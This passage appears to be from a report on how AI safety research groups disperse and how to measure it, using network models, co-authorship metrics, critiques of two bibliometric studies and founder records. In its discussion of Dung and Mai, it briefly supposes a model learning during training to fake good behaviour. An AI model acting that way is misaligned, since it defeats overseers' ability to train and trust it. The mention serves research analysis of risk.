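Separate groups may do the same work twice, but this can help confirm a result. DeepMind's researchers and Elasky's group both found that extra rounds of debate usually added little, and the result is more believable because the two teams used different models and tasks. Duplication does the most harm when groups don't share their results. Two companies that keep their failures secret can spend months on the same failed approach. The objection that dispersal fragments research is therefore mainly about lost communication between groups, and publishing negative results would answer much of it.

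New groups also compete with old ones for money and staff. A founder of Apollo Research, then a new AI safety organisation, responded to this concern in the 2023 essay *There should be more AI safety orgs*, while admitting to an obvious bias. He estimated that 2 to 20 times as many people could contribute to AI safety as there were places for them. He had no systematic data and relied on his impressions of hiring rounds and training programmes. If he was right, most of the people a new group hired would otherwise have been working on something other than AI safety.

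Three years later, Resolution's founders instead complained of a shortage of experienced researchers. Both complaints may be right, since a field can have too many qualified beginners and too few people to lead them. In that case, a spinout enlarges the field if it trains beginners, but not if it only hires experienced people away from other employers.

The essay also argues that a shortage of mentors is not a reason to wait. According to the essay, many capable mentors work at large AI companies, where they teach few newcomers, so a researcher who leaves one to run a small group might train more people than before. It suggests that such a group could begin without its own agenda, by repeating or extending other people's work for a year or so.

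The essay proposed that funders support groups of up to five people with $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. At the top rate, a group of five would need $1.5 million, so Resolution's $160 million would fund about a hundred such groups for a year, if that many good teams existed. The essay singled out Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory and Kaarel Hänni's on finding out what knowledge models contain as worth at least $500,000. Both are now at Resolution, so researchers who start separately can still combine later, when it is clearer which agendas are worth a large organisation.

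### When every branch inherits the same premise

Former colleagues may spread out and still agree about everything important. In the example of the ten researchers, suppose approaches A and B both depend on the same premise, such as that models won't hide their abilities during training. The premise is true with probability 0.6, and if it is false, neither approach can work. Each approach keeps the overall chance of success it had before, 0.467 for A and 0.18 for B. If the premise is true, their chances are then $0.467/0.6 \approx 0.778$ and $0.18/0.6 = 0.30$, and the chance that at least one works is

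$$0.6 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.778)(1 - 0.30)\right] \approx 0.507.$$

Splitting up now raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point over the 0.50 from putting everyone on A, compared with a gain of about six points when the approaches were independent. Dispersal therefore does little good if every approach depends on the same doubtful premise.

Social pressure can sustain such a premise. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models scientists who, other things being equal, prefer to do what their neighbours do. This preference generally makes a community worse at reaching an accurate consensus, and can split it into lasting camps. Alumni who mostly talk to each other might keep conforming for years after their group has closed. New colleagues could relieve that pressure or replace it with pressure to conform to different opinions.

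Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how far real alignment techniques share their weaknesses. AI companies increasingly plan to use several safeguards at once, so that one can catch what another misses. If ten safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. But if they always fail in the same cases, they will all fail together once in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

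Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Learning from human feedback, learning from another model's feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization shared almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing one.

Researchers took two of these three agendas from OpenAI to Anthropic. In Dung and Mai's comparison, weak-to-strong training adds no protection beyond what human feedback already provides, so by this measure Leike's move gave Anthropic little extra safety. But their categories are broad, and they count both methods as vulnerable to extreme or sudden advances in AI even though the reasons differ. Human feedback fails once models do work that people can't judge, while weak-to-strong training fails if one generation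 of models is too far ahead of the last. A company that used both might therefore still be safer than one that used only one. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it relies on their judgement rather than experiments.

They are more hopeful about combining debate with *representation engineering*, which finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Each method seems to cover most of the other's weaknesses, though both could fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. A funder who wanted to reduce risk might therefore do better to support one group working on each method than two groups whose methods would fail together.

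Alumni sometimes drop their old group's assumptions. Beth Barnes's experiments at OpenAI depended on honest debaters having an advantage, but her work at METR doesn't. Such a change doesn't spread the old agenda, but it makes the field more diverse.

### Whether less communication would help

Lost links might seem to be purely harmful. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, showed in 2007 that they can sometimes help.

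In one hypothetical example, four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that is in fact better. Two of them think the new treatment is probably better, with 51% and 66% confidence, so they test it. There is a 16% chance that both get mildly disappointing results. If that happens and everyone sees both results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence drops to 46%, and nobody tests the new treatment again. They learn nothing about it from working on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would still have been about 56%, and she would have run another test.

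Zollman then simulated larger groups thousands of times. Researchers in a ring, where each heard only from two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from one another, because misleading results didn't reach the whole group at once. They also took much longer, because good evidence spread slowly too.

However, the benefit is fragile. In Zollman's simulations, the better treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, a difference that is very hard to detect. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other values. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank when there were more researchers or when each collected more data per round. With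 a hundred researchers, the ring always found the right answer and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

Parts of alignment research resemble the difficult cases in which a sparse network helps, because few people work on each question and the evidence rarely favours one approach clearly. But the delay caused by a sparse network could be disastrous if superintelligence arrives within a few years, so the simulations give some support to the Resolution founders' decision to combine their groups.

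Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest better remedies than keeping researchers ignorant of each other's results. Some researchers can keep testing an option that looks unpromising, as Demski and his former MIRI colleagues did with agent foundations, or the community can demand more evidence before dropping it.

Less communication is also risky when someone is trying to mislead the community. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Holman and Bruner in which better-connected networks do best when biased participants push their own view. This matters for alignment because companies that sell AI systems also do much of the research on whether those systems are safe.

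Diversity can also last too long. Zollman (2010) found that either limited information or strong initial convictions could stop people from abandoning a good theory too early. In a passage quoted in *transient diversity*, he warned that the two together make disagreement too stable and give a worse result than either alone. A secretive organisation whose founders left their last employer on principle could easily have both. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a theory that works.

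### Is alignment research too uniform?

Dispersal alone may not diversify research, because people can change employers without leaving the AI safety community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed that community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which gave the community influence but also put its members at risk of thinking too much alike. The 2026 paper proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims.

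*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a survey and interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics. They broadly agreed that research with human participants is useful and that the field does too little of it. But those with technical backgrounds rated it less useful than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. If technical researchers start most of the spinouts, this kind of research may stay rare even if the number of organisations grows.

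*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, by contrast found a vast range of practical safety work, much of it on problems with current systems, such as how to make them resist deliberate manipulation. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI safety research. The field looks less diverse if it includes only work on catastrophic risks from future systems. That narrower definition is more relevant to the alumni of FHI, MIRI and OpenAI's safety teams, because most of them worked within it.

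Separate groups might also become more alike because they use the same AI systems. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews earlier evidence from writing and brainstorming. In one experiment, ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the collection less varied. This is only weak evidence about research, because in research an experiment can prove a popular idea wrong.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) offers a way to measure how much researchers' choices differ. It simulates a community in which everybody receives the same advice from one AI system. It counts the decisions on which each pair of researchers differs, averages the counts over all pairs, and adds up the averages over time. The total is high if researchers keep trying different things for a long time before they agree. Alignment groups could calculate something similar from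 their choices of models, methods and tests. This would be especially useful for groups like Resolution and Anthropic that use AI agents as researchers, because two organisations with no staff in common could still be taking advice from the same model.

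## Measuring dispersal with co-authorship data

Outsiders rarely know who reads whose drafts, but nearly every paper lists its authors and their employers. A *co-authorship network* maps a field by linking any two researchers who have written a paper together. Two studies have mapped AI safety this way. One found a cohesive field, and the other found a deep split between safety researchers and ethics researchers.

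### Building the network

To build a co-authorship network, an analyst chooses a set of papers and links every pair of authors on each one. Author names can be ambiguous. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the physicist Mark Newman built networks from four large databases of scientific papers. One T. Suzuki seemed to have published 1,697 biomedical papers in five years, about one a day, presumably because several people share the name. Newman therefore built each network twice, once using only authors' first initials and once using all their initials. The first method merges some different people and the second splits some people in two, so the true number of authors lies between the two counts.

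Long author lists are a bigger problem for AI safety. A paper with $n$ authors produces $n(n-1)/2$ ties, so the 48 authors of Miles Brundage's framework for AI audits produce 1,128. Most of them probably know each other less well than two people who wrote a paper alone. Newman allowed for this by giving the tie between researchers $i$ and $j$ a weight of

$$w_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{1}{n_k - 1},$$

where the sum covers every paper $k$ that they wrote together and $n_k$ is its number of authors. If two people have written three papers together, with four, two and three authors, their tie has a weight of $\frac{1}{3} + 1 + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{11}{6}$.

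Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, explain that the formula has $n_k - 1$ instead of $n_k$ because each author of a paper has $n_k - 1$ co-authors. The weights of an author's ties from one paper therefore add up to one, whether the author wrote it with five people or 500.

### Four ways to describe a network

**Largest-component share.** A component is a set of researchers who can all reach one another through chains of co-authors. The share is

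$$S = \frac{\text{researchers in the largest component}}{\text{all researchers}}.$$

Newman found that the largest connected group of co-authors contained around 80% or 90% of researchers in most of his databases. The share was only 57% in computer science, perhaps because that database took papers from just 160 or so institutions. This share is a crude measure of fragmentation, since it falls only when the last link between two groups disappears. Two labs with fifty people each would have a combined share of 100% if co-authorship connected everyone within each lab and the labs had a single joint paper.

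**Betweenness.** This measures how often a researcher lies on the shortest chain between two others:

$$B(i) = \sum_{s<t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest chains between researchers $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number that pass through $i$. If a few people have most of the betweenness, the field could fragment when they leave.

**Assortativity.** Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined a measure of how far people stick to their own group. For a co-authorship network it is

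$$r = \frac{\sum_g e_{gg} - \sum_g a_g^2}{1 - \sum_g a_g^2},$$

where $e_{gg}$ is the share of all ties that join two members of group $g$, and $a_g$ is the share of tie ends that belong to that group. It is 1 if every tie stays inside a group and 0 if people choose co-authors without regard to group. The top line is the *modularity*, $Q$. As *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) explains, assortativity is modularity divided by its highest possible value.

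Subtracting $\sum_g a_g^2$ can change the result a great deal. Suppose 82% of ties are internal. If two groups each have half of the tie ends, random mixing would make 50% of ties internal, and $r$ is $0.32/0.5 = 0.64$. If one group has 90% of the tie ends and the other has 10%, random mixing would make 82% of ties internal, and $r$ is zero.

**The external-internal index.** This is the simplest of the four. If $E$ is the number of ties between groups and $I$ the number within them, the index is

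$$\frac{E - I}{E + I}.$$

The E-I index runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter users, notes that assortativity runs the other way, so a high score there means that people keep to their own group.

The index does not adjust for group size. The online tutorial *Krackhardt's EI-index* applies it to ties between lawyers in three offices. The office with 48 lawyers scores −0.71 and the office with four scores +0.62, but each lawyer in the smaller office has only three colleagues there to form ties with.

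Large organisations have the same problem. In *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022) studied a month of email at Microsoft. On average, 9.1% of possible pairs within a team had exchanged email, compared with 0.2% of pairs from different teams. At those rates, somebody in a team of 100 with 200,000 colleagues elsewhere would have about nine contacts inside the team and 400 outside it. Their index would be close to +1 despite a strong preference for teammates. A small spinout could also look very outgoing because outsiders greatly outnumber its members.

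Assortativity is the most direct measure of fragmentation, provided the analyst has chosen the groups that might have lost touch. But none of these measures shows how diverse a field's ideas are, because they are all calculated from who wrote with whom. Four companies could pursue the same method without writing a joint paper, and two people who disagree about nearly everything can write one together. Newman noticed that the shortest chain of co-authors between two well-known network scientists ran partly through a paper on spin glasses, a topic in physics. He thought this was probably a good sign, because it suggested that people in the field came from different camps and would hold independent opinions.

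### A network of 200 AI safety papers

*What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science, covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors were in one connected component of the co-authorship network. University and company authors formed separate clusters. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central to the network.

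People with more than one affiliation seemed to keep the clusters connected. They made up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most had changed employers mid-career, and relatively few were students who had taken jobs in industry or at nonprofits. If this is right, dispersal can create links as well as break them, because a researcher who moves connects old co-authors to new ones.

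But part of the result follows from how betweenness works. An author with only one paper in the collection always scores zero. Everyone they have a tie to is also an author of that paper, so those people already have ties to each other and no shortest chain goes through the author. Anyone with different affiliations on different papers has at least two papers, so such people would be over-represented near the top even if changing employers made no difference. It would be fairer to compare them with authors who wrote as many papers for one employer.

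Judging by the published percentages, most authors probably did score zero. A quarter of the 1,815 authors is about 454, and 60% of those would be 272, but fewer than 182 authors had more than one affiliation. Both percentages can be right only if about 300 authors or fewer were above the 75th percentile, which would happen if more than three quarters of all authors were tied at zero.

The post also describes its weights incorrectly. It says the students used "Newman's weighting" but gives the formula as $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, whereas Newman's is $1/(n-1)$. On a paper with 101 authors, Newman's formula gives each tie a weight of 0.01, so each author's ties add up to 1. With the square root, each tie has a weight of 0.1 and they add up to 10, so papers with many authors still count for more than Newman intended. The students could reasonably prefer another formula, since *Full and Fractional Counting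 in Bibliometric Networks* (2016) notes that Newman's is one of several possible schemes, but they should not call it "Newman's weighting".

The mistake can't affect the 95% figure, which depends only on whether ties exist. It could change the betweenness rankings if the students used the weights to calculate them. Long author lists are common in this collection, since 1,815 authors on 200 papers means an average of at least nine per paper. Newman found about the same average in a database of high-energy physics, where a typical author had 173 collaborators. He doubted that anyone could know so many colleagues well.

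Thieser and her colleague also built a network of institutions. Its assortativity, apparently by type of institution, was only 0.087, which they took as support for the idea that collaboration across institutions holds the field together. But a paper whose authors all work for one company adds no tie to such a network. The low figure therefore shows that institutions of different types often write together, but it doesn't measure how much of their work they keep in-house.

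### Objections to the choice of papers

The students picked the papers by hand. They started from landmark papers, then followed social media and forums and searched for work by prominent researchers. They wanted the collection to represent what people in the field regard as its canon, and they also checked it against four reading lists compiled by experts.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the fellowship programme MATS, thought 200 papers was too few. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and he estimated that adding papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. He also suggested that universities might look central because these programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed this was possible, added that fellows might give their university as their affiliation for work they did elsewhere, and promised to check.

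Another commenter wrote that the collection depended on what a few websites and courses treat as canon, and that this shaped the conclusions. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers in the collection. Thieser answered that "every purposive sample is opinionated", which was why they had asked for feedback. They had considered more systematic criteria but worried that keywords would distort the results in such a mixed field. They plan to eventually compare their results with a larger, less selective collection.

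That comparison matters because their method favours a connected network. A search for papers by prominent researchers will find many that share an author. The measured size of the field also depends heavily on how it is defined. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, using a definition broad enough to include work on algorithmic fairness and data poisoning.

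### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller selected papers more systematically for "Mind the Gap!" (December 2025). They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers whose main subject was something else, which left 6,442. They excluded preprints, partly because the only way to find them was to follow connections between authors, which would have built those connections into the results.

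They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and used the keywords to classify them. They report that 83.1% of ties were within safety or within ethics. Among ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

These three percentages are exactly consistent if every tie joins two safety researchers, two ethics researchers, or one of each. But 51% of the 4,564 authors had worked on both subjects, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these people out or assigned each of them to one side. If they excluded them, the 83.1% omits the researchers most likely to connect the two communities. Random mixing would have made about 51% of the counted ties internal, which gives an assortativity of roughly 0.66, a strong division even if it doesn't describe everyone.

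Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics research, but their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few well-connected people would therefore lie on most of the shortest chains between almost any two groups in this network, and the split between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points.

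Safety and ethics researchers are also less far apart than the 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller calculated the share of pairs who could reach each other in five steps or fewer: 23.6% for two safety researchers, 16.9% for one from each side, and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

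### Why both results can be true

A network can be connected even when most of its ties are within groups. Suppose 100 safety researchers and 100 ethics researchers have 500 ties, of which 415 (83%) are within the two groups and 85 are between them. If each group is connected internally, all 200 people are in one component, and they would be even with only one tie between the groups.

The studies also tested for different divisions. Thieser and her colleague asked how institutions collaborate within a canon of safety papers, while Roytburg and Miller compared safety and ethics research across a much wider literature. Safety researchers at different institutions could write together often and still rarely collaborate with ethics researchers.

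Neither study can show what happened after a particular group closed. Each combines all its years in one network, so two people who stopped working together in 2016 still have a tie in the 2015–2025 network. Building a separate network for each period would solve this. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) used yearly networks to calculate assortativity by affiliation from 2001 to 2007. A single year might contain too few papers from a small alignment group, so periods of two or three years would probably work better.

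### Old papers and new employers

An analyst can also accidentally make a group look dispersed. Suppose six colleagues at one lab have all co-authored papers with each other. They have 15 ties, all internal, so the external-internal index is $(0 - 15)/15 = -1$.

The lab then closes. Two of the six join organisation M, two join organisation N, and two work alone. Nobody has written anything new. An analyst goes back to the old papers and lists all six under their present employers. The tie between the two people at M is still internal, as is the tie between the two at N, but the other 13 now count as external. The index becomes

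$$\frac{13 - 2}{13 + 2} \approx 0.73.$$

The index has moved most of the way across its scale without any new collaboration. The largest-component share and betweenness have not changed, because they don't depend on anyone's employer.

Analysts must use each author's affiliation at the time of each paper. A current staff list gives the wrong affiliation for earlier papers by anyone who has since moved. Even the affiliation printed on a new paper can mislead, because authors may have done the work before they moved, as Garrabrant and Eisenstat probably did with factored space models. Analysts could check whether leaving out papers from the first year after a move changes the results.

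The index also needs careful interpretation after a closure, when a high value is the better result for people worried about fragmentation. If someone at M writes a new paper with a former colleague at N, the new tie is external and raises the index, but an old link has survived. If all the former colleagues who still publish write only with people at their new organisations, the index for new papers falls to −1, and the old links may be gone.

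A more direct measure would be the share of the 13 separated pairs who write together again within, say, three years. Colleagues at labs that stay open also stop writing together, so an analyst would need a comparison group to judge whether the share is low.

Grouping people by their former lab instead measures whether its alumni write with outsiders. If the six alumni write only with each other, every tie is internal and the index stays at −1, no matter how many employers they have. In that case they have stayed in touch, but they may also still share the same assumptions.

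### Work that leaves no tie

Much alignment research appears on internet forums, usually under one name. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints on alignment. Most of the posts had a single author or a small team, partly because the forum did not let all its users add co-authors until 2019. More theoretical work tended to appear on the forum, and more applied work in preprints.

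A co-authorship network is therefore especially likely to miss people like the former members of MIRI's Agent Foundations team. In Kirchner and colleagues' data, Garrabrant had 95 articles on the foundations of alignment and Abram Demski had 94. A network that left out the forum would contain little of this work. Including the forum would add the articles but still show few ties, even if the two followed each other's ideas closely.

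Co-authorship data also omits unpublished company research, such as DeepMind's work on longer debates. This biases comparisons between employers. If a researcher leaves a university for a secretive company, their ties will seem to end even if they work with former colleagues every day. If they move the other way, they may seem to gain a new set of collaborators when they have only started publishing.

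People also help with papers without becoming authors. Roytburg and Miller thank three people for reviewing early versions of their paper, but a co-authorship network would record only the tie between the two authors. This omission is serious because fragmentation would destroy links such as reading a former colleague's draft. Acknowledgements could supply some of these links, although authors don't always thank everyone who helped.

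Analysts could also survey researchers. *How international research teams respond to disruption in their mobility patterns* (2023) used surveys to find out who exchanged information in two research networks, and publication records for a third. It warns that the two methods can produce very different networks. A survey would pick up conversations and draft-reading, but people may forget old contacts or not reply. Newman notes that they may also disagree about what counts as a connection.

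Finally, people can be co-authors without sharing a research agenda. One person may have contributed an idea and another some code, or 48 people may have signed a policy proposal for different reasons. Weighting reduces the influence of long author lists, but it can't show which co-authors agree about what alignment research should achieve.

### Adding text and citations

Text can help show whether researchers still work on similar questions. Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to convert each article's title and abstract, or its opening paragraphs if it had no abstract, into 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects got similar numbers. They then sorted the articles into five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. The model did not see the authors' names, but different people dominated different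 clusters, which suggests that the clusters reflect real differences in what people study.

An analyst could compare the articles of former colleagues before and after they separated, using the distance between texts as a very rough estimate of the difference between approaches in Stirling's formula. Kirchner and colleagues chose the number of clusters partly by judgement, and they warn that similar texts do not imply similar methods or research agendas. Text distance could also overstate differences, since safety and ethics researchers sometimes use different words for much the same thing.

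Citations show whether researchers know of each other's work even if they never write together. For example, citation data would identify outside groups that adopted OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, which a co-authorship network would miss unless those groups also wrote with people from OpenAI. Analysts can count direct citations or use *bibliographic coupling*, which links two papers if they both cite a third.

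Coupling needs weights too, because two papers can both cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as about 5,000 papers do, and have little else in common. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend dividing the weight of each citation equally among the links it creates. A shared citation of *Concrete Problems* would then add only about 1/5,000 to the link between two papers, while a shared citation of a paper on debate that only those two cite would add 1.

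Thieser and her colleague decided against using citations because they could not find a convincing way to adjust for the age of papers in such a fast-moving field, and because a citation may express approval, criticism or neither. Age is a problem for any study of dispersal, since papers published just before a group closes have had little time to collect citations. The ambiguity matters less for measuring fragmentation, because researchers who criticise each other's work are still reading it.

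Text and citations are most useful together. If former colleagues' articles become less similar but they keep citing each other's new work, dispersal has probably made the field more diverse without fragmenting it. If their articles stay similar but they stop citing each other, they may be repeating each other's work without knowing it.

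## Measuring dispersal with founding and career records

Publications provide little information about researchers who leave the field or found an organisation that fails before it publishes anything. Job histories and *founding records* can fill part of this gap. A founding record is a dated entry that lists who founded an organisation, where they worked before and what it set out to study. With enough of both, an analyst could find out whether people from closed groups start organisations more often than similar people elsewhere, and how many of those organisations continue the old group's agenda.

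### Building the table

The analyst needs a table with one row for each former member, giving their role, the dates they arrived and left, and every later job, including jobs outside research. A second, linked table has one row for each organisation that any of them founded, giving its founders, founding date, funding, first stated agenda and whether it still exists. The first stated agenda matters because agendas change, as METR's has.

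The word "founder" also needs a definition. In *Creative Unemployment*, a study of Norwegians whose employers went bankrupt, Røed and Skogstrøm (2010) counted as founders the self-employed and anyone who worked in a firm and either owned at least 30% of it or owned at least 10% and was its chief executive or a board member. Nobody owns a nonprofit, so for alignment groups the analyst might instead count the people named as founders in the organisation's first announcement. Babina (2019), in *Destructive Creation at Work*, included key early employees of American start-ups because they also bring ideas and clients with them. A broad definition adds cases but makes it harder to tell founding an organisation from taking a job at one.

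### Judging whether an agenda was inherited

Two coders should read each first stated agenda separately and compare it with the old group's. They could call it *inherited* if it keeps the questions and the standards of success, which is the same rule as for carriage. It is *altered* if it keeps only some of the questions or changes what counts as success, and *new* if the questions are different. Applied to cases from earlier sections, the rule might give these results:

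| Organisation | Founder's earlier group | Start | First agenda | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI (as a nonprofit) | FHI | 2021 | The same mission and core research as at Oxford | Inherited |
| METR | ARC's testing team | 2023 | Testing what AI agents can do | Inherited |
| METR | OpenAI's debate experiments | 2023 | Testing what AI agents can do | New |
| AVERI | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | 2026 | Independent audits of AI companies | Altered |

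METR appears twice because Beth Barnes had worked in both earlier groups, and the answer depends on which one the coders use.

Coders who know that a founder came from OpenAI may look harder for a resemblance, so the analyst should remove names and former employers from the statements. Adding statements from some organisations whose founders never belonged to the old group would also help. If the coders call a third of these unrelated agendas "inherited", the label is weak evidence of inheritance.

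Suppose the coders classify the new work of 40 former colleagues, including those who took jobs instead of founding something:

| | B: inherited | B: altered | B: new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: inherited** | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| **A: altered** | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| **A: new** | 0 | 2 | 8 |

They agree on 29 of the 40, or 72.5%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck even if they assigned the labels at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

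$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each coder assigned the three labels at random, but in the same proportions as they actually did. In this example $p_e$ is about 0.344, so kappa is $(0.725 - 0.344)/(1 - 0.344) \approx 0.58$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

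Seven of the 11 disagreements are between "inherited" and "altered", so the coders should define the boundary between those two more clearly and then code fresh cases. They should publish the kappa from before they discussed their disagreements, because they will agree on nearly everything afterwards.

The coders could take their list of about 70 agendas from Arb Research's 2025 review. The review also records each agenda's assumption about how hard alignment is, which would help the coders compare assumptions. However, the reviewers group work into an agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The coders should ignore the last criterion, because former colleagues who still work together would then share an agenda by definition. The reviewers also reorganise their categories every year, which could make a researcher seem to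 have changed agenda, so the coders should use a single edition for both the old work and the new.

### What existing records leave out

No public source contains the whole table. AI Watch, a website Issa Rice started in 2017, comes close to the first half with its database of people, organisations and positions. A study of alumni needs records of former staff, but by the site's own account, the database is missing some former staff of the main organisations, as well as many start and end dates.

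*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists the founding year, subject and estimated staff of roughly 120 organisations, but not where their founders came from. It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

Some of the list's dates are misleading. It gives 2016 as the founding year of Truthful AI, although Owain Evans was still at FHI in 2017. It lists MIRI as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation founded in 2024, so one change of direction counts as both a closure and a founding. Of the 53 technical organisations and university groups that it dates to 2021 or later, it marks only one as closed. Either young AI safety groups rarely close, or the list omits most of those that did because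 they were no longer visible when it was made.

Readers found other problems. The analysis assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. One reader who remembered 2015 thought that at most 30 people worldwide were doing this kind of research then. The model gave about 50, which the author agreed was too high. Overestimating the early years makes the field's growth look slower than it was. Another reader noticed that the estimate for 2016 had more than doubled since the previous edition, and inferred that the count for 2025 might be too low by 50% to 100%. The author replied that part of the change came from a new method of calculation.

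Grant databases have reliable dates and amounts, and they include projects too small to be separate legal entities. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the purpose of most grants only as "general support", so a coder can't identify the agenda from the description. Its list of recommended grants also omits the applicants it turned down. Organisations' names can change between rounds too. "Compassion in Machine Learning" in 2025 became "Compassion Aligned Machine Learning" in 2026, and a program that matched names exactly would count it as two organisations.

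The best records of first agendas may come from incubators, which help people start organisations. Catalyze Impact described the eleven organisations in its winter 2024/25 programme, usually with their founders, plans, legal form and the amount they wanted to raise. Because it wrote these descriptions near the start, they cover organisations whether or not they later succeeded. One was still operating in secret and was listed as "[Stealth]", but Catalyze named its founder, Jacques Thibodeau. Arb Research later listed an organisation of his, Coordinal Research, as active but without public output that year. This may well be the same organisation, but an analyst would need to ask him to confirm it.

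Automatic searches can suggest names to check, but they are not evidence by themselves. Keenable's *Two founder factories* (2026) is a machine-made family tree of 15 AI labs, with 43 career paths from five parent labs. The system began with 77 entries and discarded many that were duplicates or that it had assigned to the wrong lab. The tree covers only a selection of major labs, and its parent labs do not include FHI or MIRI. The 43 paths represent fewer than 43 people, since the founder of Perplexity had worked at three of the parent labs and has a path from each.

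### An invented example

Suppose a group of 40 researchers closes and an analyst follows all of them for four years. This gives $40 \times 4 = 160$ *person-years*, a unit that allows comparisons between groups of different sizes. Six of the researchers each found an organisation, so the founding rate is

$$\frac{6}{160} \times 100 = 3.75 \text{ per 100 person-years.}$$

If similar researchers elsewhere found 1.5 organisations per 100 person-years, we would expect $1.5 \times 1.6 = 2.4$ foundings from this group. The actual total of six is about 3.6 more than expected.

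Luck could explain the excess. If the closed group's true rate were 1.5 foundings per 100 person-years, it would produce six or more foundings about 3.6% of the time. That calculation treats the 1.5 as exact, but it is itself an estimate. If it came from three foundings in 200 person-years, there would be nine foundings in total, and if the underlying rates were equal, six or more of the nine would occur in the closed group about 16% of the time.

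The choice of "similar researchers" is even more important, because it can easily reverse the result. MATS reports that 10% of the people who finished its fellowship before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that is still active. If these alumni had finished an average of two years before the count, that would be about five founders per 100 person-years, excluding start-ups that failed. An analyst who compared the closed group with MATS alumni would conclude that the group's members founded unusually few organisations. MATS alumni are a poor match for senior researchers, so this comparison is only an illustration.

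Even with a good match and a larger sample, the excess would not prove that the closure caused the foundings. As with the disk-drive spinouts, the group may have hired people who would have founded organisations anyway. It may also have closed partly because its most enterprising members were already leaving to found organisations.

### Comparing closed groups with surviving ones

Røed and Skogstrøm tracked about 151,000 people who were full-time employees of Norwegian firms at the end of 2001 to see what they were doing in 2005. About 2.4% of men in stable firms had become entrepreneurs. The share was 3.7 percentage points higher among comparable men whose firms had gone bankrupt. For women, the difference was 1.8 points. The published version, *Job Loss and Entrepreneurship* (2014), reports the same proportional increases, 155% for men and 180% for women.

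They chose their sample before the bankruptcies because employees who see trouble coming may leave early. They also excluded owners, board members and chief executives, who might have caused the bankruptcy themselves. A similar study of alignment research could work like this:

1. Choose several groups that closed or were broken up, and find the earliest date when staff could have seen it coming.
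2. List everyone who worked there just before that date.
3. Match each person with somebody at a surviving group who has similar experience, does similar research, lives in a similar place and has founded as many organisations.
4. Follow both people through the same calendar years and search equally hard for each.
5. Repeat the process with staff lists from several years earlier, when nobody expected a closure.

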